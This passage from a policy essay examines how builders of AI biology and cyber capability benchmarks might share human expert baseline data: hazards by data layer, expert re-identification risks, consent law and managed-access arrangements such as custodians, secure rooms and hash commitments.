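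Even after a fix is released, many people take years to install it. In the CAI logs, users mentioned a flaw from 2019 most often, almost 48,000 times, followed by one from 2017. These are counts of mentions, not successful attacks, and one user can paste the same name many times. Still, Mayoral-Vilches reads them as a sign that old, unpatched systems account for much of the activity. It is safer to release transcripts after most people have installed the fix. Some of a transcript's value to an attacker will last longer, because the way an expert explores a network or recovers from a failed attempt does not depend on any one flaw.

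Biology also has some problems that people can patch, though a technique for growing a virus isn't one of them. DNA synthesis companies can update the software that screens their orders, so a way around it could stop working. A builder could warn these companies before publishing anything about Screening Evasion.

Retiring a test removes the risk of spoiling it, provided its questions are no longer used. But builders often revise a test instead of replacing it, as SecureBio did with VCT. If most of the current questions come from the original set, releasing the old answers would expose the current test.

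The other hazards remain after a test is retired. Builders tend to retire a test because models have become too good at it, so its answers may be easier to get elsewhere by then. But the hazard can also grow with time. Lewis and colleagues note that information becomes more dangerous when the technique it depends on gets cheaper, and Schneier makes a similar point about relying on technical difficulty for protection. A biology test's answers would therefore need another review before release, however old they were. Anonymous scores could be released before the test is retired, as long as the questions stayed private.

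The table gives a rough judgement of how much each layer could help someone cause harm or damage the test. It leaves out the risk to the baseliners' privacy.

| Layer | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Study protocol | Low, if it leaves out the questions and sensitive instructions | Low, if it does not identify flaws that still need a fix |
| Recruitment details | Very low | Very low |
| Per-person scores | Very low | Very low |
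| Per-item scores | Low while the questions and topics are private; higher with them, because they mark the hard steps | Low while the tasks are private; higher if they point to a flaw in real software |
| Written answers | Low for ticks without questions; high for a correct, unpublished method, and often lasting | High for an unfixed flaw, then lower as users install the fix; can spoil a live test |
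| Transcripts and recordings | High if they show a hazardous method or practical know-how missing from papers | High for working attacks on real software; some value as training data remains after a fix |

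## Can the experts be identified, and what protection are they owed?

A list of anonymous scores would be of little use to an attacker, but it could still reveal who the experts were. Many baselines come from about a dozen specialists, often in fields where people know one another, so deleting their names may not keep them anonymous.

### Why deleting names is not enough

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, uses an example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) to show how details that don't identify a person separately can do so in combination. Many people on a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one is doing both.

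In a similar case, the EU's anti-fraud office investigated a scientist for alleged fraud and did not name her in its press release, as Inside Privacy's *European Court Clarifies Concept of Personal Data* recounts. A German investigative journalist still worked out who she was, according to European Law Blog (2024). A lower court held that the press release contained no personal data, because the journalist was not an average reader. The EU's highest court overturned that ruling in March 2024, and in October 2025 the lower court ordered the European Commission to pay her €50,000, as FRA's *CJEU Case T-384/20 / Judgment* (2025) records. The case also concerned her right to be presumed innocent, so the payment was not only for revealing who she was.

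### k-anonymity and the 15-person roster

A common measure of the risk of identification is k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if at least k people share every combination of values that appears in the columns an outsider might already know, such as field and country. If k is 5, a colleague who knows an expert's field and country can't use them to narrow the search to fewer than five people. If k is 1, at least one person has a combination that no one else in the table shares.

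McCaslin and colleagues include a fictional group of 15 experts in their reporting standard, as an example of a good description. The group has six microbiologists, four synthetic biologists, three biochemists and two virologists. Thirteen are based in the US, and three have served on committees that oversee dual-use research. Their experience ranges from 4 to 28 years.

The example gives these figures as separate totals, so a reader can't tell whether either virologist served on a committee. Suppose the organisation instead published a row for each person, with field, country and committee service next to the score. Because there are only two virologists, k could be at most 2, and any detail on which they differed would reduce it to 1. If committee service were spread at random among the 15, there would be a 37% chance that at least one virologist had served, and in 92% of those cases only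 one would have. "The virologist who served on an oversight committee" would then describe one person, whose score would be in the same row. Including exact years of experience would make almost every row unique.

k-anonymity counts only the people in the table. That is the right count for a colleague who knows that Hanna took part, while a stranger would have to search among all the specialists in the field. The fictional description would make the stranger's search easier. Eight of the 15 had published research on modifying pathogens, and the organisation found some participants by writing to authors of recent papers. Others came through referrals from earlier participants, who would know whom they had suggested.

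A k-anonymous table can still reveal a score. If both virologists scored 10%, a reader learns both results without telling them apart. If their scores differ, each virologist can find the other's by ruling out their own.

McCaslin and colleagues ask for the number of experts, their specific fields, their education or experience, how the organisation recruited them, and anything about recruitment that might bias the sample. An organisation can provide all of this as group totals. It needs coarser categories only for details that appear next to individual scores.

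| Detail | Why a reader needs it | Safer form |
|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | To judge how uncertain the average is | The exact number |
| Field | To judge whether their knowledge fits the test | Exact totals for the group; broad fields next to scores |
| Experience | To check that they were experts | The minimum and median for the group, or two wide bands |
| Recruitment | To look for bias in who took part | The method, without naming small networks or laboratories |
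| Country | To see how narrow the sample is | One total for the group |
| Employer and committee service | Mainly to see whether many experts share a background | The largest number from any one employer; leave out committees |

In the fictional group, merging virology with microbiology and synthetic biology with biochemistry gives groups of eight and seven, so k, the size of the smallest group, rises to 7. Adding two bands of experience could create four groups, the smallest with at most three people, so a third column is hard to justify with only 15 people. The safest option is to publish the totals and a shuffled list of scores, with nothing connecting the two.

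### Who might look, and why it matters

The EDPB lists friends, colleagues, investigative journalists, criminals and foreign intelligence agencies among those who might try to identify someone. It cautions against assuming that nobody would try, because motives are hard to assess and can change.

Colleagues probably have the best chance of identifying an expert, since they may know the expert's specialism and when that person was doing outside work. Strangers may also be able to identify experts through freelance sites. Liu and colleagues used the screenshot feature of Upwork, where freelancers' public profiles can list past jobs.

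A published score near zero would embarrass a specialist with a doctorate. An employer might object to the outside work, especially if the task was to get DNA past a safety check. A cybersecurity employer might worry that a recording shows the company's own techniques or tools.

People with high scores face a different danger. An attacker who needs help with a task that most specialists fail would want to know who succeeded. If a row lists a top score with a rare field and a country, the attacker could use it to identify the person and might then send them offers, threats or a targeted phishing email. The likelihood of this is hard to estimate.

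### Recordings that identify people by themselves

A score alone is hard to link to a person, but a recording may be enough to identify them. Audio contains the person's voice. A screen may show an account name, a message from a colleague or a half-written paper in another window. Typed commands often include usernames and folder names. An editor can remove these, but checking hours of video is slow, and a single missed frame could reveal who the person is.

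Experts' writing and typing habits can identify them even after their names are removed, and these habits are harder to remove. In *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, Kaushik, Lipton and London describe a study in which researchers used datasets with anonymised worker numbers to train models to predict which worker had written each text. An expert's notes and code comments could be used in a similar way, and many experts have papers or software online under their own names that could be compared with them. Typing rhythm also varies from person to person, so the keystroke logs from the GAMBiT experiments may identify people even though the folders are labelled with numbers.

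Transcribing a recording removes the speaker's voice but keeps their wording. Rewriting the transcript in a neutral style would disguise the wording too, but it could destroy evidence of how the person reasoned. For many purposes, a reviewer's short summary of each recording would be enough, as with METR's failed attempts.

### Averages can leak too

Publishing only averages is safer, but it doesn't always protect individuals. The best-known example comes from genetics. Researchers studying a disease used to publish how common each of many thousands of variants was among their patients. In 2008, Nils Homer and colleagues showed how to tell from these figures whether a particular person's DNA was in the group.

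Homer and colleagues' method requires a DNA profile of the person being sought. At each position in the genome, it compares the person's variant with how common that variant is in the pool and in the general population. If the person is in the pool, the pool's frequencies are shifted very slightly towards their variants. The shift at one position reveals almost nothing, but the shifts add up over many thousands of positions. The method could detect someone who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture. If everyone in the pool was a patient with a particular disease, a match would also reveal that the person had it.

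The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) responded by moving pooled results from its public database to controlled access. In 2018, it made most of them open again but kept restrictions for studies it considered sensitive.

This attack would be difficult to use on a human baseline. A test has perhaps 300 questions, not hundreds of thousands of genetic positions, and an outsider is unlikely to have a copy of Hanna's answers. Simple arithmetic is a bigger risk, as the reconstruction of the ABC-Bench scores suggests. A table reporting that 0 of 12 experts answered question 37 correctly reveals how each expert did on it.

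Updating a published mean can also reveal one expert's score. Suppose the published mean for 12 experts is 0.33. One withdraws, and the organisation publishes a new mean of 0.30 for the other 11. The total has fallen from 3.96 to 3.30, so the expert who withdrew scored about 0.66, give or take 0.12 for rounding.

### What it would cost to add noise

Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise to each published figure. It comes with a mathematical guarantee:

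P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

M is the procedure that produces the figure, D and D′ are versions of the data that differ in one person's record, and S is any set of possible results. The privacy setting ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can change the chance of any result. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

Suppose a colleague thinks Hanna is equally likely to have scored 0 or 1. If ε is 1, seeing the published mean could make the colleague at most 73% sure of either score, even if the colleague knew everyone else's score. If ε is 5, it could make the colleague more than 99% sure.

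The noise must be large enough to hide any one person's effect on the result. With 12 scores between 0 and 1, changing one person's score can move the mean by at most 1/12, or about 0.083. The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 0.083 divided by ε. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 0.12 when ε is 1. The table compares this noise with the uncertainty that ABC-Bench's averages already have because so few experts took part.

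| ABC-Bench task | Experts | Mean score | Standard error | Standard deviation of added noise (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 12 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Screening Evasion | 13 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 9 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

For Fragment Design, the noise would raise the total uncertainty from 0.12 to about 0.17. About one time in eleven, it would move the mean by more than 0.2, enough to make a weak group look respectable or the reverse. On the other two tasks, the noise would exceed the existing uncertainty.

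Per-item scores would need much more noise, because each extra figure about the same people weakens the privacy guarantee. If a paper published the share of experts who answered each of 20 questions correctly, with a total ε of 1, the simplest accounting would allow an ε of 0.05 per question. The noise added to each share would then have a standard deviation of about 2.4, although the shares themselves can only range from 0 to 1.

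Differential privacy is therefore a poor choice for a dozen experts. It suits larger groups much better, since with 1,200 people the noise on the mean would be about 0.001. It also can't protect exact figures that are already public, such as ABC-Bench's averages.

### Are paid baseliners research subjects?

In the US, the protection experts are owed depends partly on who runs the study. Kaushik and colleagues explain that the Common Rule, the main federal policy on research with people, applies only to institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow it. Many universities are covered, but a company or a privately funded nonprofit may not be, though it can still follow the rule voluntarily.

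Where the Common Rule applies, people who are paid to take part can still be research subjects. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as a living person "about whom" a researcher obtains information, for instance by interacting with the person and then using or analysing the results. Kaushik and colleagues distinguish information about a person from information that merely comes from a person. Someone paid to label photographs provides information about the photographs and is in effect an extra member of the research team, whereas someone whose performance the researchers study is a subject.

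By this reasoning, a virologist who writes a test question is probably not a research subject, while one who answers it to set a baseline probably is. An organisation could reply that it is studying the test's difficulty, not the people. That argument is fairly good for METR's human times, which are used to measure task length. It is weaker when a developer reports that a model beat the median expert, because that is a claim about experts.

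Being a research subject may bring only light oversight. The Common Rule exempts research that only uses tests of aptitude or achievement, or similar methods, if it meets any one of these conditions:

- the researchers record the data so that nobody can readily identify the participants;
- disclosure would not reasonably expose participants to legal liability or damage their finances, education, "employability" or reputation;
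- an institutional review board, a committee that reviews research on people, checks that the privacy protections are adequate.

Screen recordings of a dozen specialists would probably fail the first condition, that participants can't readily be identified. The second, that disclosure wouldn't harm them, is doubtful because the data could reveal low scores or dangerous skills. The remaining option is review by an institutional review board. Kaushik and colleagues add that researchers can't declare their own work exempt.

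Kaushik and colleagues also note that the definition covers researchers who use or analyse the information they collect, but perhaps not those who remove the names and pass the data to another team. To close this loophole, they would add the word "releases" to the definition. A builder that has averaged the scores has already analysed them, so the change would matter mainly for notes and recordings it collected but never studied.

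### When coded data is still personal data in Europe

EU data protection law covers information about identifiable people. Organisations often pseudonymise data by replacing names with codes and keeping the key separately. If a builder gives Hanna the code "participant 4" and keeps the key, her scores are still personal data for the builder, but they may not be for a university that receives the file without the key.

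The EU Court of Justice considered this question in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments in coded form to the consultancy Deloitte, and several people complained that nobody had told them.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 107/25* (2025), the ruling held that coded data are not always personal data for every holder, because the coding may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the SRB had a duty to tell people who would receive their data when it collected their comments. It could identify the writers then, so whether Deloitte could identify them later did not affect that duty. The ruling interpreted a regulation for EU institutions, but Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised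 data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) notes that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has essentially the same definition of personal data.

Under the GDPR, a university might therefore be free to treat Hanna's coded baseline scores as anonymous, but the builder would still have had to tell her at the start that the university might receive them.

The Court also held that personal opinions are closely linked to the people who express them, and this probably applies to an expert's written reasoning. Burges Salmon's *Pseudonymised data* relates this to an earlier case in which an examiner's comments on written answers counted as information about the examiner. Graders who write notes on doubtful answers may therefore need protection too.

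The EDPB's draft guidelines limit how far a recipient can rely on the ruling. If the recipient is likely to pass the file to someone who may be able to identify Hanna, the file is personal data for that transfer. A contract that forbids re-identification doesn't count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical protections. If one person in a file is identifiable, such as a conspicuous virologist in the fictional group of 15, the whole file counts as personal data unless the holder treats that person's records separately.

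These details could change. The public consultation on the guidelines ran until October 30, 2026, according to SKW Schwarz, while EU lawmakers were discussing changes to the GDPR. The Commission had put its own reading of the ruling into a proposed law, which the Council of the EU rejected, according to *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026). The GDPR also doesn't cover every builder. It may or may not apply to a US nonprofit that hires a virologist in Sweden through a freelance site, depending on the circumstances.

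### What a consent form must say

According to HHS, when a study collects identifiable information, the Common Rule normally requires the consent form to say one of two things. Either researchers might remove the identifiers and then use or share the data for future studies without asking again, or they will not use or share the data for future studies even with the identifiers removed. A builder that hopes to release anonymous scores needs the first statement.

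That statement doesn't cover a recording that remains identifiable. For such material, researchers can ask for broad consent, which is advance agreement to a range of future studies. The form must describe the kinds of research, the information involved, whether it might be shared, and which types of institution might use it and for how long. Unless participants will be told about each study, the form must also warn them that they might have refused some of them. In Europe, organisations can combine broad consent with separate requests as new projects arise, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*.

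An expert might be happy to share scores but not a recording, so researchers should ask about each layer of data separately on the consent form. They should also tell experts about uses they may not expect, such as training an AI model on their typed commands, and explain that withdrawing later won't recall files that others have already downloaded.

### Old data without consent to share

The hardest case is data that an organisation collected without asking the experts about later sharing. If the organisation promised in the consent form not to share the data, it should keep that promise. If the form didn't mention sharing, the organisation can ask the experts now. It may have only a dozen people to contact and probably still has their payment details, so asking would cost far less than running a new baseline.

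Under the Common Rule, a review board can sometimes waive consent. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, must not be practicable without the waiver, and must not harm people's rights or welfare. It is hard to argue that asking for consent is impracticable when the organisation can still reach the experts, but easier when it can no longer find them. If someone refused broad consent, the board can't waive consent for later use of their identifiable records.

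Truly anonymous scores may not need new consent. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, and the Common Rule exempts some later research on data that researchers record without identifiers, provided they don't contact or re-identify anyone. Recordings rarely count as anonymous, though reviewers might be able to inspect them in a secure data room if the original terms allow it.

Even when an organisation respects an expert's refusal to release a score, readers may be able to work it out from published figures. Suppose 12 experts are scored from 0 to 1, 11 agree to release their scores, and the mean for all 12 is already public as 0.33. A reader can subtract the 11 scores from 12 × 0.33 and find the missing one to within 0.06. To protect the person who refused, the organisation would have to withhold at least one more score. The reader could then calculate only the total of the two missing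 scores, although a total close to 0 or 2 would still show that both were close to 0 or both close to 1.

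## How could the data be shared with some people and not others?

A builder that can't publish a record can still let some people use it. There are five main ways to do this, and most have been tried in genetics or medicine.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What a user may publish | Main cost | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release on request | The builder | Whatever the builder's agreement allows | Staff time for each request | The builder turns critics away or ignores them |
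| Independent custodian | A committee at the custodian | Findings, but not the files | Reviewers and legal agreements | An applicant lies, or copies spread |
| Secure room | The custodian, which also checks results | Results that pass the check | Secure computers and people to check results | Someone takes out records disguised as results |
| Third-party inspection | The builder and the inspector, who agree on the scope | Only the inspector publishes, in an attestation | The inspector's time | The statement is vague or the scope too narrow |
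| Delayed release | The builder, ideally by setting a date in advance | Anything, after the release | Very little | The date slips, or the data come too late to matter |

### Asking the builder

An applicant tells the test's builder who they are and what they plan to do, signs an agreement and receives a file. SecureBio already shares the VCT questions on request, so it could add a table of expert scores with little extra work.

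The problem is that the builder decides who may check its work. It can refuse a critic or not reply. When Peters asked the people who built several sets of hacking tasks for solving times, none answered.

A builder can make its access decisions less arbitrary by publishing its criteria first. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) covers the similar problem of limiting access to software that could help someone engineer a pathogen. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends matching access to the tool's level of risk and gives guidance on what makes a user legitimate and how to verify a user's legitimacy. A builder could apply the same approach to each layer of baseline data. It could also promise to answer requests within 30 days, give reasons for any refusal, and ask for changes to a user's draft only to remove hazardous or personal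 details.

### Handing the data to a custodian

In October 2025, *Science* published a study by Microsoft researchers and others of weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders. The most sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, access works as follows:

1. A researcher gives IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use.
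2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the researcher is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work.
3. The researcher signs an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms.
4. IBBIS provides the material. It comes in several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to critical software.

The plan also allows for declassifying material when the risk subsides, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently, but did not state the amount in its announcement.

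Most of this would work for human baselines, but the non-disclosure terms would need care. Suppose a user rescored the ABC-Bench scripts and found that several of the zeros came from small coding mistakes. The finding would be useful only if the user could publish the new median and explain the mistakes. Microsoft says the arrangement allows others to replicate and extend the work, but does not specify what users may publish. An agreement for baseline data should explicitly allow users to publish any statistic or criticism that does not reveal a hazardous method or identify an expert.

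### The record of NIH's genetic data

IBBIS's scheme is too new to have much of a track record. The US National Institutes of Health has shared genetic data under controlled access since 2007, on a far larger scale.

A senior researcher applies online, and an official at the researcher's institution approves the application. According to NCBI, the NIH centre that runs the main database, a committee then checks that the planned use fits the limits on the dataset. BioData Catalyst, a platform for heart, lung and blood research, warns that this often takes two to six months.

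Approval to use the data lasts a year and can be renewed. Under NIH's standard agreement, users may not pass the data on or try to identify anyone, and they must report a breach within 24 hours. NIH publicly posts the lead researcher's name and a project summary, and it strongly encourages users to publish their findings.

Known violations are rare. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* lists 38 violations among 42,292 approved requests up to July 2018, or about 0.1%. GAO, the US government's audit agency, counted 40 more between then and May 2024, ten of which were only failures to cite the database. But NIH does not routinely audit how users protect the data. It investigates when it has reason to suspect a problem, so some violations have probably gone unnoticed.

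One of the most serious failures began with a misleading application. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* (McIntire, 2026) reports that an American professor applied in 2018 for data from a study of children's brains, saying the project was about sex differences. In an email, a collaborator had called this "a sneaky way" to get data for studying race and intelligence. The professor denies misleading the National Institutes of Health.

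NIH ordered the professor to stop work in 2019. About a year later, while still investigating, it approved the professor's request for data from a second, larger study called ABCD. The group later produced at least 16 papers claiming biological evidence for racial differences in intelligence, a claim mainstream geneticists reject. NIH suspended the professor's access in 2021. By then the professor could not say for certain whether a collaborator had kept a copy of the first dataset.

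A committee can verify an applicant's workplace more easily than their motives, but even a workplace check can fail. According to McIntire, a researcher in China obtained the ABCD data in 2024 by faking an affiliation with an American university.

NIH has since tightened its rules, which has made research harder for some honest users. It now rejects new requests from China and other "countries of concern", partly because reviewing them took so much work. Users of the ABCD data also need highly secure computers. Michelman (2026), in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research*, reports that a group at the University of Louisville lost access for two months because it had none. The group wanted only brain scans and questionnaires, but the security rules for the genetic data covered the entire dataset. A custodian of baseline data would make the same mistake if it required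 someone who wanted only a list of scores to meet the security rules for screen recordings.

People whose data is shared may also want to know if it is misused. The leaders of the ABCD study decided not to tell families about misuse. They explain in the *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* that they wanted to avoid causing distress and drawing attention to the papers. Several families told McIntire that the study should have told them. With a dozen baseliners, a custodian could promise in advance to email each one after a breach.

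### Bringing the analyst to the data

A secure room, either physical or online, lets analysts run code on the data but not copy the files. The custodian checks the results before they leave. Clinical-trial platforms often work this way. Johnson & Johnson lets the YODA Project at Yale University decide who may use its trial data, and approved researchers work on a secure platform. Vivli, a nonprofit, offers a similar workspace for data from trials by many companies and universities.

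The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) provides access to some of its genetic data in physical rooms. According to GAO, the CDC will not release results that contain individual records, could identify someone or do not match the approved research question. All of Us, NIH's large health study, uses an online workspace and forbids users from publishing findings about fewer than 20 participants. That rule suits a study of more than a million people but would block every result from a 12-person baseline. A baseline custodian would have to judge each result on its content, for example by allowing a corrected median but not a table that links scores to specialisms.

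UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people, shows what can happen when nobody checks the results researchers download. In April 2026, three listings on a Chinese consumer marketplace offered its data for sale. Researchers could not download the original files from UK Biobank's online platform, but they could download their own results, and UK Biobank had no system for checking what those results contained (UK Biobank, 2026). In one case, a postgraduate used a colleague's login, altered the data and exported them. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. It closed the platform and said in June that it would not reopen it until it could check what researchers took out.

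Carelessness can also cause leaks. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* reports that in the month before the listings appeared, UK Biobank confirmed that researchers had accidentally published participants' data online dozens of times.

UK Biobank expects manual checks to take a lot of work because so many people use its platform. A baseline custodian might get only a few requests a month, each for a page or two of results, so one careful person could probably check them all. That person would also need to read the analyst's code, because an analyst could hide individual scores in the decimals of an ordinary-looking chart.

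Secure rooms protect privacy better than they contain hazardous knowledge, because an analyst who can't take out 12 hours of screen recordings can still remember the main idea of a solution. If the analyst only needs to count or compare scores, the custodian can run the analyst's code without showing anyone the underlying files. But checking whether a grader misjudged a biology answer requires reading the answer, so the custodian would still need to carefully vet anyone who does this.

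### Sending in an inspector

With third-party inspection, one trusted outsider sees the records and tells everyone else what they contain. The builder and the inspector agree on a list of questions, then the inspector examines the files and publishes an attestation. This can take as little as a few days of a specialist's time, and evaluators who already work inside AI developers could do some of it.

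Medicine has a good precedent in Medtronic's trial data on a product that helps bones in the spine fuse. Medtronic gave the data to Yale, which commissioned two outside teams to analyse it separately. Both published in 2013, and neither found a clinically important reduction in pain compared with a bone graft, the older method. Readers could compare the two analyses even if they never saw a patient's record.

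An attestation's usefulness depends on which questions the inspector answers. Readers would learn almost nothing from "We reviewed the baseline and found it satisfactory." For ABC-Bench, a useful attestation would state how many people attempted each task, what the median score was, how many of the zeros came from faulty code, and whether the graders made the same corrections for people and models. It should also disclose who paid the inspector, which records the inspector did not see, and whether the benchmark's builder could change the attestation's text.

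If the builder pays, chooses the inspector and writes the questions, the inspector has little reason to look for problems. A custodian could choose the inspector instead, and outsiders could submit questions. An inspection will still miss problems that nobody thought to ask about, which people exploring the data might find by accident.

### Waiting

Delayed release is simple and inexpensive, and anyone can check the data once it is public. Microsoft and its partners kept their screening project confidential for about two years and made it public only after DNA synthesis companies had widely adopted fixes. For baselines, delay works best for records that would spoil a test or expose a fixable flaw.

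A builder that delays publishing the data has to tie publication to a date or an event. If the event is the test's retirement, the data may never come out, because a builder that keeps revising its test may never retire it. A fixed date is harder to avoid, provided the builder deposits the file with a custodian at the start and can postpone publication only by giving a public reason. Even then, the model in question may be two generations old by the time readers get the data. They could still learn whether the builder's methods were sound, but it would be too late to question the decision to release that model.

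### Proving that nobody changed the file

Under any of these arrangements, readers may wonder whether the builder tidied up the data before sharing them. A hash commitment can rule out changes made after the commitment. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

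The builder publishes the file's fingerprint when it finishes the baseline, preferably before testing any model. A year later, an inspector computes the fingerprint of the file the custodian holds. If the two fingerprints match, the file has not changed.

A fingerprint does not reveal the file directly, but someone may be able to guess the contents. Suppose 12 experts can each score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the file is a sorted list of their scores. The number of possible lists is:

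C(12 + 5 − 1, 5 − 1) = C(16, 4) = 1,820

A computer can calculate the fingerprints of all 1,820 lists in well under a second and find the one that matches. If the published mean is 0.33, only 57 of the lists need checking. Keeping the scores in participant order raises the number of possible lists to 5¹², or about 244 million, which an ordinary computer could still check in minutes.

The solution is to add a salt, a long random string, to the file before calculating the fingerprint. Someone would then have to guess both the scores and the salt, and a salt of 256 random bits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. The builder gives the salt only to the inspector, along with the file.

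It would be sensible for the builder to make a separate commitment, with its own salt, for each layer of each baseliner's data. The builder could then prove that the scores are unchanged without revealing the recordings. If Hanna withdrew and asked the builder to delete her records, inspectors could still verify everyone else's.

A matching fingerprint does not prove that the original data were correct. A builder could also commit to several versions and later reveal the most flattering one, so it should publish one commitment for each baseline, somewhere that reliably records the date. Someone also has to keep the exact file, because opening it in a spreadsheet program and saving it again can change the fingerprint even if every score stays the same.

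### Why US export rules can favour publication

US export rules treat open publication more leniently than restricted sharing. The Export Administration Regulations generally do not apply to published unclassified information. "Published" means available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, so a file shared under a non-disclosure agreement does not count.

If information is still covered by export rules, sending it abroad is an export. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States also counts as an export, called a deemed export, unless that person is a permanent resident or has certain kinds of protected status. Whether a deemed export needs a licence depends on the information and the person's nationality.

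A builder might therefore need a licence to show a file to one vetted virologist from abroad, but not to post the same file on the internet. Not needing a licence is no reason to post a dangerous method, since the rules don't measure how much harm it could do. A separate exemption covers fundamental research that the people involved intend to publish without restriction, so it may not apply to records that a builder plans to keep closed.

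In practice, export controls matter for only some layers of the data. Anonymous scores are very unlikely to count as controlled technology. A detailed method for producing a listed pathogen might count, as might some technical information for developing hacking software. The builder should check whether any of its files are controlled before it chooses a custodian, because giving them to one outside the United States, such as IBBIS in Geneva, could itself be an export.

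### The dispute over GISAID

An independent custodian can have too much power. GISAID, a database of virus genomes, lets laboratories share data while keeping their rights to it. Users must identify themselves and accept its terms. GISAID (2026) reports that the average country or territory shares 90% of its SARS-CoV-2 sequences only through GISAID, so a researcher who loses access may have no other source for them.

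GISAID gave some groups an extra data feed for public websites. On October 1, 2025, it stopped updating the feed for Nextstrain, a project that tracks how viruses evolve. According to Bedford and Neher (2025), *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, GISAID cited limited resources and said too few people were downloading the data packages Nextstrain had prepared. Bedford and Neher reply that the feed's main purpose was to keep Nextstrain's public site up to date, and that one shared file could serve all such websites.

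GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's analysis itself and hand over the results. Bedford and Neher considered this unworkable because their software changes constantly and they wanted to keep their analyses separate from other people's. The same objections would apply to a secure room where only the custodian's staff could run the code.

GISAID gives a different account in *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026), saying that the developer welcomed the offer and then never followed up. It also describes ending three other feeds, and says that the user kept ordinary access in all these cases. One user had allegedly shared login details, and another had let a dashboard go out of date. A third had promised to show only totals, but GISAID says the dashboard let strangers download detailed records of more than 17 million viruses.

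The last allegation is the most serious. In a letter ending the agreement, GISAID (2025) gave worked examples of rebuilding complete records from the dashboard, CoV-Spectrum. It also quoted CoV-Spectrum's public statement that bulk downloads of sequencing data had never been possible. If the examples are accurate, GISAID had good reason to act, since laboratories had shared their data on the understanding that GISAID would enforce the terms.

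GISAID's case against Nextstrain seems weaker, because its stated reasons for ending the feed were cost and low use, though GISAID also alleged earlier violations of its terms in answers that Nextstrain (2025) published in full. Bedford and Neher wrote in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (February 2026) that they no longer expected the feed to return.

GISAID had faced earlier claims that it punished its critics. South China Morning Post's *Global virus database GISAID pledges clarity on operations* says that a 2023 article in *Science* reported that researchers had lost access after criticising GISAID, and that GISAID denied this. GISAID also locked out a group of virologists after Chinese scientists complained about how the group planned to use their data. GISAID said this was a "last resort" because the virologists had ignored its questions, according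 to Kopp and Corin, writing for the campaign group US Right to Know.

Outsiders can't easily settle these disputes, partly because GISAID writes the terms, investigates violations and decides the penalty. One developer got an appeal, but it went to GISAID's own Compliance Board. NIH has similar discretion on paper, since its agreement lets it refuse or end access "for any reason".

A custodian of baseline data could avoid much of this by listing in advance the only grounds for refusing access and giving written reasons for each decision. It could also give users notice before cutting them off, except in an emergency. Appeals should go to people whom neither the custodian nor the builder appoints. A second custodian with a copy of the files would also help, because users could apply there instead.

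### Who would pay, and would critics get in?

Esposito and Zhang advise test builders to publish their procedures and withhold only the questions still in use, which would leave a custodian with less to protect. Scores are neither questions nor procedures, so this advice alone doesn't settle who should see them.

Esposito and Zhang also explain that builders are likely to spend too little on good tests because they receive only part of a test's value to society. Suppose another $50,000 of checking would be worth $200,000 to the public, but the builder would gain only 20% of that, or $40,000. The builder would lose $10,000 by doing it. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend public or quasi-public funding and independent governance. The same reasoning applies to a custodian, which mostly benefits readers who pay nothing.

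The cost need not be large. As an invented example, suppose a custodian handles 30 requests a year, each taking ten hours of specialist time at $100 an hour. That comes to $30,000 a year, not counting legal advice and secure computers, which an endowment of $750,000 could cover at a 4% return. Such an endowment would be extravagant for a single test, given that METR's baselining for its original time-horizon paper cost more than $150,000, so it makes much more sense for many test builders to share a custodian.

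The money could come from governments, philanthropists or AI developers. EBRC (2026), a consortium of engineering biology researchers, wants the US government to build managed-access infrastructure for biological data, which might also hold baselines. But a government custodian may have to follow national security policy, as NIH did when it stopped accepting new requests from China. Developers can afford to pay, but the data could be used to check their own claims, so they should have no say over individual requests. The YODA Project is a useful model because Johnson & Johnson helps fund it but Yale decides on the requests.

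Critics could still struggle to get access, even if nobody meant to exclude them. NIH does not allow students or postdoctoral researchers to lead an application, and IBBIS's committee looks for legitimate scientists. abstractapplic, who showed where one of METR's task times came from, would fail such standards for using a pseudonym. Peters might have failed too, since his first study of hacking tasks was a hobby project. GISAID is more open, at least in principle, because it says it treats all users equally whatever their scientific credentials.

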